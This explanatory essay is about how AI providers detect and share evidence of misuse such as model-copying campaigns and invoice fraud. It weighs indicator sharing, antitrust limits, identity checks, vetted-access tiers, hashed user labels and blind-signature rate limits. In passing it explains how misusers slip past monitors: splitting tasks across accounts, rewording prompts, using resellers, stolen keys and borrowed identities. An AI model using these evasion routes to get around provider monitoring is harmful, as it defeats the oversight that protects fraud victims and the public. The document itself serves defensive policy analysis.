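In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. This suggests that they had moved beyond sharing information about general weaknesses to sharing information about particular campaigns, which is needed to detect coordinated misuse.

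Model copying suits this kind of exchange because the same developer may copy several models through the same resellers, cards and proxies. A provider could share a list of addresses or suspicious cards without including any prompts.

It is hard to judge from public information how much sharing has helped. Alibaba's campaign against Claude began about two weeks after Bloomberg's report, so sharing evidently didn't prevent it. Sharing may have helped Anthropic find the accounts sooner, or helped OpenAI and Google block similar accounts, but none of the companies appears to have published evidence of this.

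AI companies also notify each other directly. OpenAI closed accounts belonging to five government-linked hacking groups in February 2024 after working with Microsoft, which already tracked those groups' other activities. Anthropic told other providers about the dating apps, and Okta sent its findings on resellers to four companies. The sender can notify only the team able to act and leave out everything that team doesn't need. But investigators must know whom to contact, and the public usually learns of a notice only if the sender mentions it.

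### The AI centre that hasn't opened

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC devoted to a technology rather than an industry, and would probably let AI companies share threat information and brief the government. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a draft plan was under government review but had no timetable. No opening appears to have been announced since.

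Some existing centres doubted the need for a new one for AI. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the technology industry's IT-ISAC, makes the case for using existing centres instead. These already have members, secure systems and working relationships, though an AI-specific centre could employ people who can recognise suspicious patterns of model use.

Other initiatives in 2026 mostly address different problems:

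- In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share software weaknesses found by AI, as Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports. That helps companies repair their software but doesn't identify anyone misusing a model.
- In August more than 120 technology organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, describes confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, prompt notice to affected organisations and independent governance. It could eventually publish detection rules, which would help providers recognise a method of attack without seeing anyone's prompts.
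- In October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, points out that CISA was missing from it, although CISA runs much of the government's existing exchange with industry.

### What can one provider usefully send another?

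David Bianco, a security analyst, argued in 2013 that some indicators are harder for an attacker to change than others. An attacker can get a new hash by changing one byte of a program and a new address by renting another server, but changing how a group works is much harder. The table applies this idea to AI providers and adds what each item may disclose.

| Item | Can another provider look for it? | What it may disclose | How easily can the actor change it? |
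|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Yes, where users upload files | Almost nothing | Very easily |
| Network address | Yes | An innocent person's or company's connection | Easily |
| Payment card or email address | Yes, on accounts it sells directly | A real person, perhaps a victim of theft | At some cost |
| Hashed end-user label | Rarely, because customers create labels differently | A person's identity, if someone guesses the input | By opening a new account |
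| Fixed prompt used by many accounts | Yes, if it can scan text | Mostly the operator's own instructions | By rewording it |
| Complete suspicious prompt | Yes, if it can scan text | Secrets of a customer or a stranger | By rewording it |
| Description of a method | Yes, after building a detector | Very little | With difficulty |

Network addresses transfer easily, but they work less well for API traffic than for ordinary hacking. The gang's reminders reach the provider from Quillmark's server, so if the provider shared that address, competitors might block Quillmark and all its honest users. To get the gang's own addresses, the provider would have to ask Quillmark, which would need a lawful reason to hand them over.

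Sharing complete prompts carries a different risk, because they can contain customers' confidential information. If Anthropic had sent OpenAI and Google sample prompts from Moonshot's traffic as evidence of copying, it might have given two more companies the working passwords that one of Moonshot's customers had typed in. Automatic filters can remove names and card numbers, but a confidential business plan has no standard format for them to detect.

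A provider can often share only part of a request. For example, Anthropic could compare the requests in which Alibaba's operators used a fixed prompt, extract the text they have in common and send it to other providers. Because the operators wrote that text, it is unlikely to contain anyone else's confidential information. This method depends on repeated wording, so it would fail against a group that rewrote every request.

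In the invoice gang's case, a provider could share an even smaller piece of information, the false supplier's bank account number. Other providers could search for an exact match, and the number is part of the fraud. But the provider would have taken it from Quillmark's content, so it would need permission to disclose it. It would also first have to discover that the supplier was false.

### When competitors act together

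AI providers are competitors, so competition law limits how they cooperate. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because it differs from sharing prices or business plans. The 2015 Act explicitly exempted the exchange of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law.

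Even with the exemption, the Act doesn't permit companies to fix prices, organise boycotts or exchange customer lists. OpenAI could tell Google that a certain card had paid for accounts that used stolen keys, and Google could investigate and reach its own decision. If the two agreed in advance to ban anyone the other had banned, a court might treat that as a boycott. Sharing raw traffic would also be risky, since it could show Google which businesses buy from OpenAI and how much they use.

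Model copying raises the most serious competition question because the suspected copier is also a rival. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have a legitimate interest in stopping fraudulent accounts, but they also benefit commercially if DeepSeek or Moonshot develops more slowly. They would be in a stronger position if they shared evidence of fraudulent accounts and left out judgements about which companies deserve access. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, but it has not published the detailed rules. EU law encourages companies to share information about cyber threats but has no matching exemption from its competition rules.

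### Getting off a shared list

Shared blocklists can make a mistake hard to appeal. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the pictures as child abuse, and Google closed his account. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore it. He knew which company to appeal to, but if Google had also shared his email address, several companies could have acted on the same mistake, as with the café owner.

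The technical formats can partly help with this. A company that made a mistake can mark its STIX record as revoked, and the recipients' software can delete the indicator. An expiry date limits the damage if nobody notices the mistake, which is especially useful for network addresses because internet companies reassign them to new customers. But revoking an indicator doesn't reopen accounts banned because of it, so each recipient has to record which bans relied on the indicator and review them if the original company withdraws it.

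Some people would still need a way to start that review. A sharing group could let banned users ask an independent office whether a shared indicator contributed to their ban, and the office could send the case back to the company that supplied the indicator. The office would have to answer carefully, because a gang could submit its own accounts to find out which ones investigators had discovered. It could review a case without confirming that the account was listed, but an honest user would then learn only whether the account had been reopened.

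## What stays hidden when data cannot be pooled, and can identity checks help?

Sharing warnings doesn't help when each company holds only a piece of the evidence and none has recognised the misuse. According to OpenAI's policy paper *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), attackers already use several models, accounts and platforms, and "no single lab will have the full picture". A provider that can't get the missing data may instead try to learn more about who its users are.

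### Six blind spots

| What the provider lacks | What it still has | Who else could see the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Content, under zero data retention (ZDR) | Results of live checks, traffic volumes, billing records | The customer, or an automated monitor such as EFS or PSP, within that customer's records |
| History, after deletion | Account records, and any flagged text or scores it keeps for longer | The customer; victims who kept the messages they received |
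| End users behind an API customer | The text, and a label for each user if the customer sends one | The API customer, for its own product |
| Users behind a reseller or cloud company | Traffic from the reseller's accounts; on some clouds, almost nothing | The reseller or the cloud company |
| Activity at rival providers | Its own part of the activity, and any indicators the rivals share | Each rival, for its own part; a bank or email service that the actor uses throughout |
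| Use of downloadable models | Nothing | A hosting company, if one runs the model; otherwise only those who see the results, such as victims and banks |

These gaps can overlap. If Quillmark had ZDR and bought Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic would have neither the gang's text nor Quillmark's account records, and Amazon would have little beyond traffic and billing data.

Deletion matters most when victims are slow to notice the fraud. A building firm might not discover that its supplier was fake until an accountant reviews the year's payments. By then a 30-day log no longer contains the gang's requests, so the provider can't search them for the supplier's name.

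A reseller is often best placed to see misuse but has the least reason to report it. Okta points out that a reseller running its own gateway can read every prompt that passes through it. The reseller could sell those prompts or use them to train a model, and it would lose paying customers if it reported their misuse.

Downloadable models leave the widest gap. The company that made the model receives no requests, so retention terms and account checks make no difference. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require "inference providers", which host and run models, to secure the systems they control. Such a rule could cover a hosted copy of a model but probably not one on the gang's own laptop. Even a provider covered by the rule could secure its systems without checking what users do with them. Investigators may have to start from the results of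 the misuse instead, as they could with the 70 fake news sites.

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues found that if a provider can't link the identities behind a divided task, monitors that compare requests can't reliably stop the task without refusing too many honest users. This finding supports making identities more reliable.

### Checking who the customer is

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists monitoring and access control as the two safeguards developers use once a model is available. Identity checks are a form of access control.

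OpenAI may ask for proof of identity before it unlocks certain models or features. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes separate checks for businesses and individuals. A business gives its legal name, address and, if asked, a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. An individual photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. Okta reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced similar checks for some new accounts, using the verification company Persona.

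OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. This rule could do more against coordinated misuse than the ID check itself, because each extra verified account requires another person. Under this rule, whoever ran the 29 accounts that produced fake news in Bangladesh would have needed 29 people with valid ID.

The earlier example of 100 slightly suspicious requests roughly illustrates the benefit. If the gang can find only four people to verify, it must send the requests from four accounts instead of 25. The chance of at least one alarm rises only from about 19 to 24 percent, but an investigator who opens a flagged account finds 25 related requests instead of four and is much more likely to recognise the plan.

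However, the identity check covers only the provider's own customers. Quillmark and Deskhand are honest companies and would pass, and the gang's members would never have to prove their identity to anyone.

A check at registration also doesn't help when thieves steal a key afterwards, as Storm-2139 did, because the verified records then identify the victim. Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with tokens that expire quickly, and requiring a passkey, a login credential tied to a device, to open an account. Okta sells tools for both, but reports that it hasn't seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud campaign it tracks. Requiring a passkey makes mass registration more expensive without collecting names.

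### Approved access for dangerous work

A provider can limit its riskiest capabilities to people it has vetted. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the company was expanding such a programme to thousands of individual security workers and hundreds of teams. Members get fewer refusals on certain models when they do defensive security work. The programme is now part of OpenAI's Daybreak product and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers tasks such as analysing malware and checking software fixes. Daybreak Red is for advanced security testing, and OpenAI reserves it almost entirely for organisations.

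OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out what a company has to do:

1. It applies, and Persona checks that the business is genuine.
2. OpenAI decides whether the company is eligible and for which tier.
3. To use Daybreak Red, the company makes its staff log in through a single system that it manages.
4. It switches on access for particular people or projects, which must be doing internal work.
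5. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that needs separate approval, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from network addresses listed in advance. A stolen key is much less useful from anywhere else.

Daybreak members may not resell their access, build it into a product or pass outsiders' requests through it. At least for members who obey the rule, this solves the problem that a provider can't see who is using its model through an API customer.

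A smaller group also produces fewer false alarms. The earlier detector flagged about 1,000 honest accounts in a million. Among 5,000 approved accounts, it would flag about five, and staff could phone all of those five. The real number would probably be higher, since security testers' honest work can look like an attack.

OpenAI wants software to look for patterns in what a company's staff ask, even after it has checked the company's papers and network addresses. That seems sensible, since a vetted company can still have a dishonest employee. Approval for Daybreak doesn't include ZDR, and a ZDR project that uses GPT-6 Cyber generally has to set up Private Safety Processing as well. In April, OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on "no-visibility uses" such as ZDR, especially on other companies' platforms, where it may know less about the user and the purpose.

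Providers can also adjust their safeguards to the person. Astra, released in September, is the first model that OpenAI judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that for accounts the company considers higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests and the monitors take in more context. It doesn't explain how OpenAI decides which accounts are higher risk.

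Outsiders also know little about who gets access. Fortune (2026) reports that the first testers with full access to Astra's hacking abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Anthropic chose which partners could use an early Mythos model for defensive work. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes this approach as more restrictive than OpenAI's.

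OpenAI has a similar programme for life scientists who need less restricted models. A provider could set permissions according to expertise, so that a virologist gets detailed answers about viruses but no extra help with hacking. But proof of expertise doesn't show how someone intends to use it. The researchers on the virus-research platform that Anthropic banned were life scientists, and an employer's letter might have made their requests look safer.

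OpenAI's *Enterprise trusted access for cyber*, the application form for companies, acknowledges that these measures won't prevent all misuse. They wouldn't affect the invoice gang, because writing a polite reminder doesn't require special approval.

### Labels for end users

Safety identifiers, the hashed labels that API customers can attach to requests, let OpenAI judge one end user's requests together. If the requests look suspicious, OpenAI may hold back the reply while it runs extra checks. If it is confident that the user has broken its rules, it blocks the label, and the user's later requests to the affected models fail. OpenAI can't currently unblock a label, which makes a mistaken block hard to correct.

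The label identifies a user only as well as Quillmark does. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests using a session ID, so the same person may get a new label on every visit. Labels also don't carry over automatically between OpenAI's services, so Quillmark has to send the same one with both text and picture requests.

Quillmark and Deskhand will produce different labels for the same email address if each company mixes its own secret key into the hash to prevent guessing. Quillmark then sends H(q, email) and Deskhand sends H(d, email), where H is the hash function and q and d are their keys. OpenAI can't turn one label into the other without a key.

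Gateways can further obscure who is making requests. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that when a provider requires a user identity, the gateway includes the customer's label in its own hash and never forwards the original. Requests without a label all share one identity for the whole account, so a thousand people could look like a single user.

A provider could make every customer use the same login service, which would give each person the same label in every product. This would link a gang member's activity across both products if they used the same login. It would also link an honest person's questions about a divorce in one product to their questions about a difficult boss in another, which the separate keys exist to prevent. Using private set intersection to compare only banned users would be less intrusive.

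### Limiting use without naming the user

Anonymous rate-limited credentials let a provider cap how much each person uses a model without knowing which requests are whose. They rely on blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in 1982. A simple version with a limit of 100 requests a day works like this:

1. A user proves their identity to an issuer, which may be the provider or an outside company.
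2. The user's software invents 100 random serial numbers, disguises them and sends them to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the disguised numbers without learning the originals, and gives that person no more until the next day.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on each original number.
5. Every request to the model carries one number and its signature. The provider checks the signature and rejects any number it has already seen.

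A toy version keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3. If the serial number is 5, the software picks 2 as a disguise, raises it to the power 3 to get 8, and multiplies to get 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves 7. The issuer signs this 7 by computing 7⁷, which leaves 28. The software removes the disguise by multiplying by 17, because 2 × 17 = 34 leaves 1. This gives 28 × 17 = 476, which leaves 14. The provider checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves 5, so the signature is valid. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the provider sees only 5 and 14. Even if one company is both issuer and provider, it can't match the two pairs.

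Apple uses blind signatures to authorise requests to Private Cloud Compute, its cloud for AI features, without linking the requests to a user. Newer designs replace a batch of blindly signed numbers with one credential that can produce a limited number of valid tokens in each period.

The cap works against some campaigns if it is low enough. At 100 requests per person per day, Alibaba's copying campaign would have needed about 30,000 verified people on its busiest day. But an honest programmer with a coding agent may send far more than 100 requests a day. If the provider raised the cap to 1,000, the campaign would have needed only about 3,000 people, fewer than the number of accounts it already had. Moonshot's accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day, far below either cap, and the invoice gang needs only five requests in total.

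A valid token shows that somebody hasn't used up their allowance, but not why they are making the request. Because the tokens are anonymous, the provider also loses the account labels that many detectors rely on and has nobody to ban. Cryptographers have designed credentials that let users prove they didn't send any request on a banned list, without revealing which requests they did send, but somebody still has to recognise a bad request before it can go on the list. People can also give their tokens away, so the issuer's identity check doesn't prove who is sending the requests.

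### When API customers must watch their own users

Quillmark knows more about its users than the provider does, and it can ask them what they are doing. Providers therefore leave part of the policing to their customers. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that monitoring end users may also be appropriate for developers who build on someone else's model. OpenAI expects its customers to keep blocked users from opening new accounts.

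OpenAI enforces this through the customer's own access. If an organisation's traffic repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI emails a warning, and if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. This gives Quillmark a good reason to find a user who keeps asking about dangerous chemicals, but no reason to look for the gang, because polite reminders never reach a high risk level.

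A careless customer may not know where to start investigating. If Quillmark has sent no labels, it learns from a warning that one of its thousands of users is a problem, but not which one. ZDR can leave it with even less information. OpenAI sends customers some safety alerts about possibly unintended actions, such as a data transfer, but OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* specifies that the reason is blank for ZDR requests. A small firm may fail to investigate even when it wants to, and cutting off its access then punishes its honest users.

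These duties fail entirely with a complicit customer, such as a reseller that serves banned users. The customer creates the labels, so the provider can't assume that each one stands for a real person. But the provider's staff could sign up for the customer's product as ordinary users, send a few harmless requests over several days and check that the same label arrives each time. They could also compare the number of labels with the size of the business that the customer described when it applied. These tests would catch careless companies more reliably than determined ones, because a dishonest customer might treat the testers well and everyone else differently.

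An API customer that fails to check its users mostly risks losing its supplier, whereas a bank can face large penalties for failing to check its customers. A reseller with thousands of spare accounts has little risk of losing access at all.

### What identity checks cost

Identity checks keep out some people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI doesn't accept digital ID cards or mobile driving licences, staff can't override a failed check, and applicants can't get details of the decision. In a forum post titled *Requesting Staff Assistance*, one developer reported failing because a Taiwanese ID card was in Chinese and the account was in English, and then being unable to try again with a passport. This is one person's report, but the World Bank estimates that around 850 million people have no official ID.

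OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key. OpenAI also removed some approved individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee they would be approved. People without approval can still use OpenAI's ordinary models, so they lose much less than someone banned by every provider. But a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the extra help as much as a large company does.

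Identity checks also create records worth stealing. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs through an outside company that handled customer service. An AI provider that links a passport to months of prompts would hold more revealing records, which a court could order it to hand over. That risk might deter a journalist's source, or an employee who wants to know how to report a crime, from asking questions.

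Providers may also be tempted to judge people by rough signs of location. According to Okta, Anthropic developed a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, but said it would remove the system because it had since developed other methods. Most people in those time zones have nothing to do with resellers.

Criminals can get around identity checks by using other people's identities. Banks verify every customer, but launderers still find money mules who will lend their names. An identity check makes each account more expensive, which is a much bigger obstacle for a campaign that needs 25,000 accounts than for a gang that needs five.

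There is a strong case for checking the identity of people who want help breaking into protected systems. The possible harm is severe, relatively few people need this help for honest work, and those who fail the check can still use the ordinary models. For bulk registration, a provider could begin with passkeys and usage limits, which deter large operations without collecting passports. Asking every Quillmark user for a passport would be much harder to defend, because thousands of people would have to hand over their documents to write letters, and the gang would need to borrow only a handful of passports to get through.
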